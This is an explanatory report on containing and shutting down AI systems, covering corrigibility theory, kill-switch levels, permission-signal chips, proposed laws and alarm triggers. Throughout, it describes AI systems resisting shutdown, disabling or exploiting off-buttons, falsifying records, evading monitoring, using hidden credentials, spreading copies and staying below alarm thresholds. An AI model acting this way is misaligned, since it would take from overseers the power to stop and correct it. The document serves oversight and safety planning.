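Designers of any impact penalty must choose a baseline, the state of the world against which they compare the result. If they use the world as it was when the system started, the system loses points for changes that would have happened anyway and has a reason to prevent them. It might try to stop people from building houses, for example. Designers could instead use the world as it would have been if nobody had switched the system on. But if the system cured a patient who would otherwise have died, it would lose points for as long as she stayed alive,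 which would give it a reason to undo the cure. Attainable utility preservation removes that reason by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing can be dangerous, as when an AI system is driving a lorry round a bend and would crash if it didn't steer. The penalty would still count steering as a deviation from the baseline.

A low-impact system may also allow harm that it could have prevented. If it discovered that another AI was about to release a pathogen, stopping the release would change the future a great deal and so could carry a large penalty. A world full of low-impact systems would therefore be no better defended against an AI without such limits. Small effects can also add up. A million systems could each take over one minor decision from a person with little penalty, and gradual disempowerment would continue.

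Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires someone to calculate how well the system could achieve every extra goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee any particular rate of harm. Their version for language model agents replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. It penalises an action whose scores differ from those of a cautious default, and it raises λ after a harmful result and lowers it after a safe one. In their tests, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent close to the chosen rate of harm. However, the method controls the average rate of harm over many actions and learns from failures, so it can't learn from an existential catastrophe in time to prevent it.

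### Accepting shutdown

If an AI system lets its operators switch it off, they can stop it without knowing exactly what has gone wrong. Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with correction from outside. Such a system reports or repairs broken safety measures, makes sure that any systems it builds are corrigible too, and doesn't manipulate its programmers. Corrigibility matters most where operators or governments couldn't force the system to stop.

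An AI system could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of almost any other goal.

Designers could try to solve this by rewarding the system for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and the operators press the button half the time. The system's expected score is 6 points if it leaves the button alone, so it would give up to 4 points to disable it. If shutting down is worth 20 points instead, its expected score is 15, and it would give up to 5 points to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

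Soares and colleagues examined a proposal called utility indifference, which adds a correction so that the two outcomes are always worth the same:

correction = expected value if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if someone does

In the first example the correction is 8, which makes shutting down worth 10 as well. The system shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything just to make a press more or less likely.

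But the system also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for the machines on a building site, and making them obey the button would take slightly longer. The correction makes up for the lower value of an incomplete shutdown, so the system leaves that code out to save time. When someone presses the button, the system stops but the machines keep running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore distinguishes whether an AI system decides to obey from whether it and all its subagents have actually shut down.

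Utility indifference can also make a system act as if it could avoid bad luck by having itself switched off. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But utility indifference values shutdown at whatever the system expects to get if nobody presses the shutdown button. Suppose the system builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so shutdown is also worth 10 points, and the system expects 10 either way. A more powerful system might do something destructive after every bad outcome so that people would switch it off.

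Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later proved that one type of agent is corrigible in a broad range of simplified model worlds that satisfy certain constraints.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. They prove that if the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by letting her decide, and it does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her.

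For instance, suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If it lets her decide and she always gets it right, she allows only the good action, which is worth 6. If she is right with probability r, letting her decide is worth:

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4

This is more than 2 only if she is right more than 60% of the time, so the result depends on how reliable the robot thinks her judgement is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. An AI system far more capable than its operators might see them much as the car would see the toddler.

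The robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what people want, and it could be certain and wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who design a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can always tell it when they are unhappy with its actions. The system would be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

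Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the difficulty doesn't depend on the details of one proposal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the argument, which assumes that an agent plans ahead by reasoning backwards from the final outcomes and that its preferences are consistent in several ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If such an agent prefers what it expects when nobody presses the shutdown button to what it expects when somebody does, it will reliably prevent the press when it can. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the press.

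Designers could avoid this result by building an agent that has no preference between the two outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game, and looks for conditions under which blocking a shutdown is never the system's best choice. An agent has "incomplete preferences" if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor regards them as exactly equal. The theorem also describes ideally consistent agents, and today's language models may not be consistent enough for it to apply. Shutdown resistance is still a concern even if it doesn't apply, because some frontier models have resisted shutdown in experiments, according to research cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026).

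### Getting the limits into real systems

Most of these theorems assume that designers can write down what a system maximises and add a term to it. Language models get their behaviour from training, so developers have no line of code where they could insert a correction for shutdown. The methods of Yu and colleagues and of Overman and Bayati avoid this problem by leaving the model unchanged and choosing among the answers or actions it proposes. These methods can work on a model whose goals nobody understands, as long as everything it does passes through the selection step.

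That dependence also makes the limits easy to remove. A thief who copied the model could run it without the selection step. A company whose cautious system was losing customers to a less cautious rival could lower λ or raise the number of candidate answers without retraining anything.

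## Shutting AI systems down from outside

An emergency shutdown acts on the machines running a model rather than on the model's choices, so it can stop the model even after a thief has removed its built-in limits. Whatever has gone wrong, an AI system needs chips and electricity, and it needs a network connection to do much outside its own building. Computing power is therefore the most obvious shared requirement for a general safeguard to block.

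Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls the things an AI needs to keep running "survival dependencies" and lists five: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power supplies. An advanced AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but some of them might be enough to keep it running in one region. They are listed roughly in order of how much damage shutting them down would do to everyone else, from least to most, so planners would rather start with data centres than with the power grid.

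Blocking a shared requirement works only if somebody can take it away. The chips, cables and power lines belong to many companies, and as Scribner points out, a strong AI system runs on several computers at once, so unplugging one machine would not shut it down.

### Who holds each switch

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide written by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that people can stop an AI system at several levels, from the software to the power supply of the building that houses it. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that made the model. For example, a developer can close a customer's account, but it may have to ask another company to cut the building's power.

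*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the options in six levels. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company running the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
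| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily, or cancel its passwords and other credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has credentials nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, owners of shared data centres | Officials miss a connection or lack clear legal powers |
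| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The lowest rungs already show signs of trouble. Colgan and colleagues say that AI agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about. The fifth rung is hard because one missed connection can spoil the whole effort. If a data centre has 20 connections and officials have an independent 95% chance of closing each, they have about a 36% chance of closing all 20.

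Feldgoise and colleagues note that every level has both precise and blunt switches, so a higher level isn't always cruder than a lower one. Network engineers can block one internet address or cut the links between many, and a data centre's staff can disconnect one chip or the entire site. The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company may only need to block that person's access, and its other customers won't notice. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, companies may have to coordinate several broader shutdowns at once.

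Feldgoise and colleagues say that before anyone gives an order, officials may have to work out where the incident is coming from, which is the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it has worked. Officials can't answer all of these questions in advance for a danger nobody has described, but they can find out who controls each possible measure and how to reach those people at any hour. That preparation would help whatever the danger turned out to be.

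### Chips that need permission to run

Most steps on the ladder depend on finding the AI, but hardware that runs only while it receives a permission signal could be stopped without knowing where the AI is. Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, told Hall that manufacturers could make every data-centre chip require a message from "the authorities" every minute. If the authorities withheld it, all the chips would stop within about a minute, including any that a rogue system was using in secret.

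Because the chips would stop so quickly, a fault in the signalling system lasting a few minutes would also stop every data centre that relied on it. If chips could run for a day without a message, engineers would have time to repair the fault, but a dangerous AI would have up to a day longer to act.

The mechanism also has to be in nearly all the chips. If a country had a million AI chips and 95% of them needed permission, the other 50,000 would keep working after the signal stopped. If one copy of a model needs 100 chips, those 50,000 could run 500 copies. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the sites that could have produced it. Older chips and chips from countries outside the scheme could therefore keep a rogue system running.

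Gruetzemacher would extend the idea to robots, which would need regular cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. Large power stations and grids would keep a physical off switch that no hacker could bypass, and restarting them would take two people on site. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around. They have to be in place before a crisis, and Gruetzemacher says it is unclear which organisation could manage such an ambitious programme.

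### Automatic breakers and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework uses the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If control can't be regained, a response plan is useless and prevention is the only remedy. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the response should depend on whether the loss was accidental or adversarial.

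In an accidental case, no AI is trying to defeat its operators. For example, many systems might react to one another too fast for people to follow, and use up a market's cash or a grid's spare power. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for this, meaning automatic measures that people set up beforehand and can reset quickly. Gruetzemacher also recommends that they fail safe, so that tampering with a breaker disconnects the system. US stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. According to Scribner, OpenAI is working towards similar "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

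In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control and will adapt to whatever people do. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Officials take increasingly severe steps, each with approval from a higher level of government, and keep each one in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Circuit-breakers are politically easy to introduce because they resemble safety devices people already accept, whereas preparing to escalate requires legal and military-style arrangements at national level.

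The framework has three classes of severity:

- Class 0 incidents need only local measures, up to the closure of a single data centre.
- Class 1 incidents justify substantial restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down parts of the cloud, cutting networks or disabling robots.
- Class 2 incidents justify a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. This would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

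Officials should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. A possible exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, for when people can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

Unlisted dangers are hard to fit into this scheme because nobody will have classified them as accidental or adversarial. Mistaking a hostile system for an accident could be serious, because circuit-breakers are designed to be reset quickly and a reset would give the system another chance to do harm. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart is very important but leaves the problem for later work. The framework also classifies gradual disempowerment as accidental, although circuit-breakers are meant for fast-moving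 events.

### Before anyone switches it back on

Turning off a data centre doesn't delete the AI. Gruetzemacher therefore divides the response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which makes sure it can't resume. If people restore the power and networks without neutralising the threat, they face the same danger again, and a hostile system may have learned from the attempt to stop it.

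After an accident, neutralising the systems may only require disabling whatever let them coordinate. Computers could then restart in a "safe mode" while engineers check them. An adversarial system, however, might have left dormant copies on other devices, or it might persuade someone to release it. If people can't rule this out, the surest remedy is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

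An AI system that has been shut down is therefore safe only as long as people can keep it off. A reactor that has shut down doesn't look for ways to restart, so nuclear engineers never had to solve this part of the problem.

### Whether US officials could cut the power

Colgan and colleagues concluded that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do it both lawfully and fast enough.

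In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the AI gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting money from them. The company's monitoring doesn't detect this because the AI is supplying false records. The developer can't intervene because the licence gives it no control over the adapted model or the hardware. That leaves the data centre's operator. If the operator refuses to shut the system down, the realistic option is to go to court, which takes time.

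The white paper calls disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". Even if the electricity company cut the power on official orders, the machines might keep running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, which their owners had installed for that purpose. Officials might also fail to find the right building, and they would face unresolved questions about which laws apply and which institutions can act.

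The six rungs are also unlikely to fail independently. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or falsify the evidence they rely on. An AI that did this would be trying to make several rungs fail at once.

The legal finding mainly concerns moderately dangerous systems. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might disregard the legal obstacles if a system obviously threatened civilisation. Physical obstacles such as diesel generators would remain, though officials could send someone to switch a generator off. The legal finding still matters for existential risk because a catastrophe may look like a moderate incident in its early stages, when stopping it would be easiest.

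A more fundamental limit is that the white paper explicitly considers only systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. It says some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an AI can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

For that harder case, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study by its physical scientist Michael Vermeer in 2025. Vermeer considered what governments could do about a rogue AI that had spread across the world's computers. Gruetzemacher summarises the options as follows:

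- Governments could shut down the internet.
- They could set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics over a large area.
- They could release other AI programs, either to hunt down the rogue system or to multiply so fast that they starved it of computing power.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably or effectively, partly because they depend on very demanding assumptions. A country that acted alone and at short notice would run serious risks and probably still fail, so governments need to plan together before a crisis. Because the countermeasures are so weak, Vermeer considers it most important to prevent such a crisis from arising.

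Gruetzemacher is a little more hopeful about shutting down networks. A partial shutdown could disrupt a rogue AI even if a complete one is impossible, although copies of the AI would probably survive around the world. The hunting programs seem less promising in an emergency. They would not immediately cut off anything the rogue AI needs, and they would probably have to be as unconstrained as their target to work. Gruetzemacher would use them only for cleanup after containment.

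An AI system is much easier to shut down if it runs in one known place. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, and that local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen by September 2026. A worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible.

### The law at the end of 2026

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from July, would guarantee that AI companies can shut down their own systems. No US federal law does this now, according to a supporter of the bill quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

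The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do any of these things. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

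Some of the qualifying incidents are specific, such as unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. But the bill also counts any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This wording suits unanticipated dangers because officials could act without first working out how the system might cause harm.

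The bill's coverage of companies is narrower. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the mid-sized company would probably earn too little for the bill to apply, and the developer would have no way to shut the system down. The bill also wouldn't cover a laboratory that had built a powerful model but not yet sold anything. The secretary would update the definitions every year, which could close such gaps. More seriously, the bill works through the company, so it can't reach copies that the company doesn't control. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

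Hall reported in mid-September that the bill was still in committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, though members could reintroduce it.

California has moved faster but has no shutdown law either. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, citing AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security measures. The order asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Their recommendations were due on 16 November and appeared two days later.

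*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement, says that companies should develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), from the Lost Coast Outpost, explains that the state would use this power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they could shut them down, which is stricter than requiring a written plan.

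All of this needs legislation. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The full headline refers to superintelligences "created in the US", which points to a limit of any national switch. A British order could close a data centre in Britain, but it would have no legal force over a model running in Virginia, just as an American order would have none over a data centre in Asia.

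### Which pathways a shutdown would stop

A shutdown can prevent a catastrophe only if the danger still depends on AI systems that are running, people can reach almost all of the hardware involved, and they can manage without whatever they turn off. These conditions matter more than what the AI is trying to do.

Shutdown measures work best when a dangerous system is running on identifiable machines. If an AI is still confined to its developer's data centre, the developer can stop it without understanding it, whether it has the goal of taking over the world or a fault that no researcher has imagined. If the danger is a group using an obedient AI to seize power, the group may own the data centre and control the simpler shutdown measures. Outsiders would then have to cut the network or the power, or enter the building.

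Shutdown is much weaker against a system with many copies. If 1,000 copies are running and people eliminate all but one, the remaining copy needs only ten doublings to replace them. At one doubling a day, the shutdown would gain ten days. People could use that time to fix the weaknesses that let the AI spread, but the shutdown alone wouldn't end the danger. A similar problem arises when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because no company can then withdraw it.

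Shutting down an AI system would help while a pathogen is still a design, but it comes too late once someone has released the pathogen or launched a missile. After a release, shutdown might even deprive doctors of a tool they need to develop a vaccine.

If people can no longer manage without AI, shutting it down would be dangerous even if the machines were easy to find. A shutdown might return control to people, but many of them would die if they couldn't restore essential services in time. A temporary shutdown wouldn't help much, because the same pressures to rely on AI would remain when it came back on.

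A single danger can move from one of these situations to another. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has just escaped but hasn't yet established itself elsewhere, and so still depends on machines that people can identify. A shutdown during that period might succeed completely, but a week later it might reach only some of the copies. This short window is a particular problem with unlisted pathways, because people who don't know what to look for are likely to notice the danger late.

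## Knowing when to act

Evacuating a building protects people from a fire, a gas leak or a bomb. But if the only alarm is a smoke detector, a gas leak won't trigger an evacuation, because the alarm detects only dangers that produce smoke.

Emergency shutdown has the same weakness, because somebody has to either decide to use it or build an automatic trigger. Either way, they have to choose something to watch for.

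### Three kinds of trigger

The most obvious trigger is a warning sign described in advance. World Health Organization rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating some AI incidents the same way. Without waiting for anyone to come to harm, officials would escalate a case to international level as soon as an AI system helped someone with a weapon of mass destruction, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked from the company, or the developer lost control of the model.

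A trigger based on a list of warning signs catches an unanticipated danger only if the danger produces one of those signs along the way. Many might, since an AI system with a plan nobody has imagined may still need to copy itself or deceive its developer. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear consensus on the best warning signs, and it notes that models may behave differently in tests and in use.

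Legislators have tended to choose signs that appear late. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, a leak of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also makes harm a condition in nearly all cases, according to Gomez and colleagues. A developer may detect a leak but be unable to see what happens next, and if the result is an existential catastrophe, proof of harm may come too late.

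A failsafe can have a broader trigger, which is any departure from normal. Banks freeze cards when spending looks unusual, and they don't need a list of what thieves buy. Data centre staff could similarly watch for unusual power use or network traffic. This assumes that the danger will push something they measure outside its usual range, and that conditions were safe to begin with. Normal is also hard to define for AI, because companies keep releasing new models and finding new uses for them.

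A failsafe can also activate when a regular "all is well" message fails to arrive, as in Nitzberg's proposal for chips that stop without a permission signal. This works well for dangers that disable the monitoring or prevent staff from responding, and nobody has to identify the danger. But the danger has to interrupt the message, and an automatic message will keep arriving as long as the server that sends it is running. If people must confirm that all is well before sending the message, they have to decide what to check, which again means looking for warning signs or departures from normal.

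OpenAI's emergency procedure requires staff to pause an activity if they can't dismiss an alarm about it in time.

### Most alarms will be false

Suppose a real emergency occurs in one week out of 10,000. A detector catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly goes off in 1% of ordinary weeks. Over 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years, it will produce 0.9 real alarms on average and about 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

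0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

That is about one alarm in 112, with a false one roughly every two years. If 100 companies each ran such a detector on their own systems, there would be about one false alarm a week among them.

The detector is still useful, because an alarm makes an emergency about 90 times more likely. Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm the response would do. A measure that always works is worth taking on average when the harm it would prevent is more than 112 times the harm it causes. Pausing one company's agents for an hour could easily meet that threshold, but shutting down a national power grid probably wouldn't, since false alarms would trigger a shutdown every two years.

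How much harm a failsafe could justifiably do to prevent human extinction depends on how likely an emergency is to end in extinction. If extinction were otherwise certain, a one in 112 chance of saving eight billion people would, counting only expected deaths, justify a measure that killed 71 million. But most emergencies wouldn't end in extinction, and if only one in 1,000 would, the figure falls to about 71,000. No government could keep a system that killed thousands of people every two years without preventing a disaster, so it would probably be shut down before the real emergency came.

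A better answer is to check again before doing anything drastic. If each additional check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the results are:

| Checks that must agree | Emergencies caught | Chance that the alarm is real | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 0.9% | about 2 years |
| Two | 81% | 45% | about 190 years |
| Three | 73% | 99% | about 19,000 years |

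A failsafe that requires more checks to agree before it acts will miss more emergencies and take longer. Pausing the system does little harm, can be reversed, and can provide some of the time the checks need, so it makes sense to pause at the first alarm and save drastic steps until other checks agree. Gruetzemacher says that shutting down critical infrastructure would require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but concedes that such confidence may be impossible to get quickly. The checks may also not be independent, since an AI system that falsifies its operator's records could defeat every check that relies on them.

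A company can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it during normal operation, but it has to guess how many unanticipated dangers the detector would catch, because it has no examples of them. Testers can stage attacks, but only ones that somebody has thought of.

### Automatic halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges have more experience with automatic triggers than AI companies do. At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its share markets. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the main index moved by more than 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by more than 7%. Prices fell by 7% on 4 January, the first trading day, and trading ended early. On 7 January trading ended within half an hour of opening, and that evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker.

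Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts thought its two thresholds were too low and too close together. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from BOFIT, an institute at the Bank of Finland, calculated that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times the previous summer. It also attributed the slump partly to the end of a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders.

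Economists had already suspected that a circuit breaker could speed up a fall. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier, which can make price movements worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled how this happens. Investors can't sell during a halt, however bad the news, so they become less willing to hold shares as a halt approaches. Some sell, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. This brings the price closer to the threshold for a halt, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

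Chen and colleagues tested the model on futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers used data from 2013 to 2020 to compare trading at different distances from the threshold, so they didn't have to rely on the few occasions when trading stopped. As the market neared the threshold, prices swung more, large falls became more likely and trading increased. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that price falls also became more likely in Chinese index futures when a halt was imminent.

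Studies of actual halts in the United States suggest the opposite. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 7% falls in share prices halted US stock trading four times in ten days. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their industry advisers, found no support for a magnet effect and concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. Prices fell further after each halt but never reached the next threshold, at 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reported that traders had held back just before the halts. But exchanges have an interest in defending their own safeguards, and four halts in one crisis are not much evidence.

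Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices neared the threshold in March 2020, so it would probably have been fine without the halts. Even with second-by-second records, experts can disagree afterwards about whether an alarm was worth acting on. Chen advises setting thresholds wide enough for the market's normal swings and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as falling prices.

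American exchanges took decades to settle on their present thresholds for halting trading. In October 1997, a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading, so the exchanges decided the limit was too low and raised the first threshold to 10%. In May 2010, prices fell by about 9% in 13 minutes and quickly recovered, without setting off the breaker. The exchanges later lowered the threshold to 7%.

The lesson that applies best to AI is that people react to a threshold before it is reached. If customers expect an AI service to shut down, they may rush to finish transactions or copy their data, adding to the load on a system already in trouble. A capable AI might also learn where the threshold is and stay just below it. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI system that expects to be replaced might take significant risks. If so, it could act before an alarm goes off. Because an AI could plan around a threshold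 and share prices can't, the market evidence may understate the problem.

The spacing of thresholds matters too. If the signal for a drastic shutdown comes soon after the signal for a mild one, nobody has time to see whether the mild one worked.

The trial and error that stock exchanges used to set their circuit breakers would work less well for AI. Exchanges could correct their mistakes because needless halts lasted only minutes or hours and the market survived the crash that their breaker missed. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to adjust the threshold. Exchanges could also watch a share index, a single public number that has no equivalent in AI. AI companies could still use small incidents to tune their triggers, but relying on those triggers for larger incidents would mean assuming that the signals are similar.

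### Dangers that set off nothing

Gomez and colleagues tested eight escalation criteria on ten AI incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harms that built up gradually. When a chatbot harms someone's mental health over many conversations, no single conversation may look serious. The framework caught such cases only because it let officials group incidents with the same cause, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

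Grouping doesn't resolve what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", which have no clear beginning or end. For example, OpenAI reported that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting this as an emergency would keep the alarm sounding permanently, but not counting it could mean that the alarm never sounds.

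Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the way banks handle fraud. Banks expect some losses and escalate only when these exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how common, severe or widespread a harm is.

Monitoring for abnormal changes could catch a sudden rise in psychological harm, but gradual disempowerment might never look abnormal. Suppose a regulator investigates whenever the share of government decisions made by AI without human review rises by more than five percentage points in a year. If the share rises by two points a year, it can go from 10% to 90% in 40 years without triggering an investigation.

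A regulator could set a fixed limit on dependence on AI, such as 50%, and act when it is reached, however slowly the share has risen. Or it could test whether people can still take over, for example by requiring hospitals to show every year that they can treat patients for two days without AI. The Bank of England already makes financial firms decide how much disruption would be intolerable. Neither approach depends on why people became dependent, so both could work even if nobody had foreseen how it would happen.

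However, a hospital can pass a two-day test by postponing operations, which it couldn't do for a year. Several organisations might also each pass while relying on the same emergency staff, so they would have to practise together. And people who can still do a job may have no say over it. Civil servants might still be able to write a budget by hand, for example, while their government always adopted the AI's version.

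It is also unclear where to set the limit. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They say nobody knows when society will enter that state. A cautious regulator would therefore set the limit low and have to defend it while AI seemed to be working well.

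When a hospital fails the test, the remedy is to retrain staff and restore old equipment, not to shut down its AI. This work could take years, so the alarm has to come well before the last people who know how to do the job without AI retire.

### Deciding to stop

People may not act on an alarm even when it is correct. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one would be trivial to build, because stopping a system disrupts operations and puts its operator at a competitive disadvantage.

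False alarms make this reluctance worse. An engineer who shut down a system at every alarm from the detector described earlier would be wrong 111 times out of 112. If managers punish mistakes, staff will learn to wait for certainty, and the detector will be useless. International aviation rules call for investigations of near misses without blame, and AI companies could treat needless shutdowns the same way. Somani and colleagues also recommend legal protection for employees of AI companies who report dangers.

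Politicians have their own reasons to hesitate. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a crisis. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

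Existing definitions of loss of control don't settle when to act. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill that counts it as a loss of control when an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that could include a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. Another definition they quote requires a system to escape all human efforts to contain it, by which time an alarm would be pointless. Without an agreed definition, they warn, officials could raise false alarms over minor incidents and also miss early signs of serious ones.

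Stix and colleagues distinguish deviations, which are fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" losses of control, which do great damage but can still be contained, and "strict" ones, such as human extinction. These categories help officials match the response to the damage. They are less help in deciding when to act, because a strict loss of control may begin as a deviation, and Stix and colleagues don't say which deviations are warnings of something worse.

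Officials may also agree that there is an emergency but disagree about who caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former American officials and policy analysts responded to a simulated cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants wanted to confront China if it was behind the attack, but if a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help to stop it from spreading. They couldn't do both, and they didn't know who was responsible.

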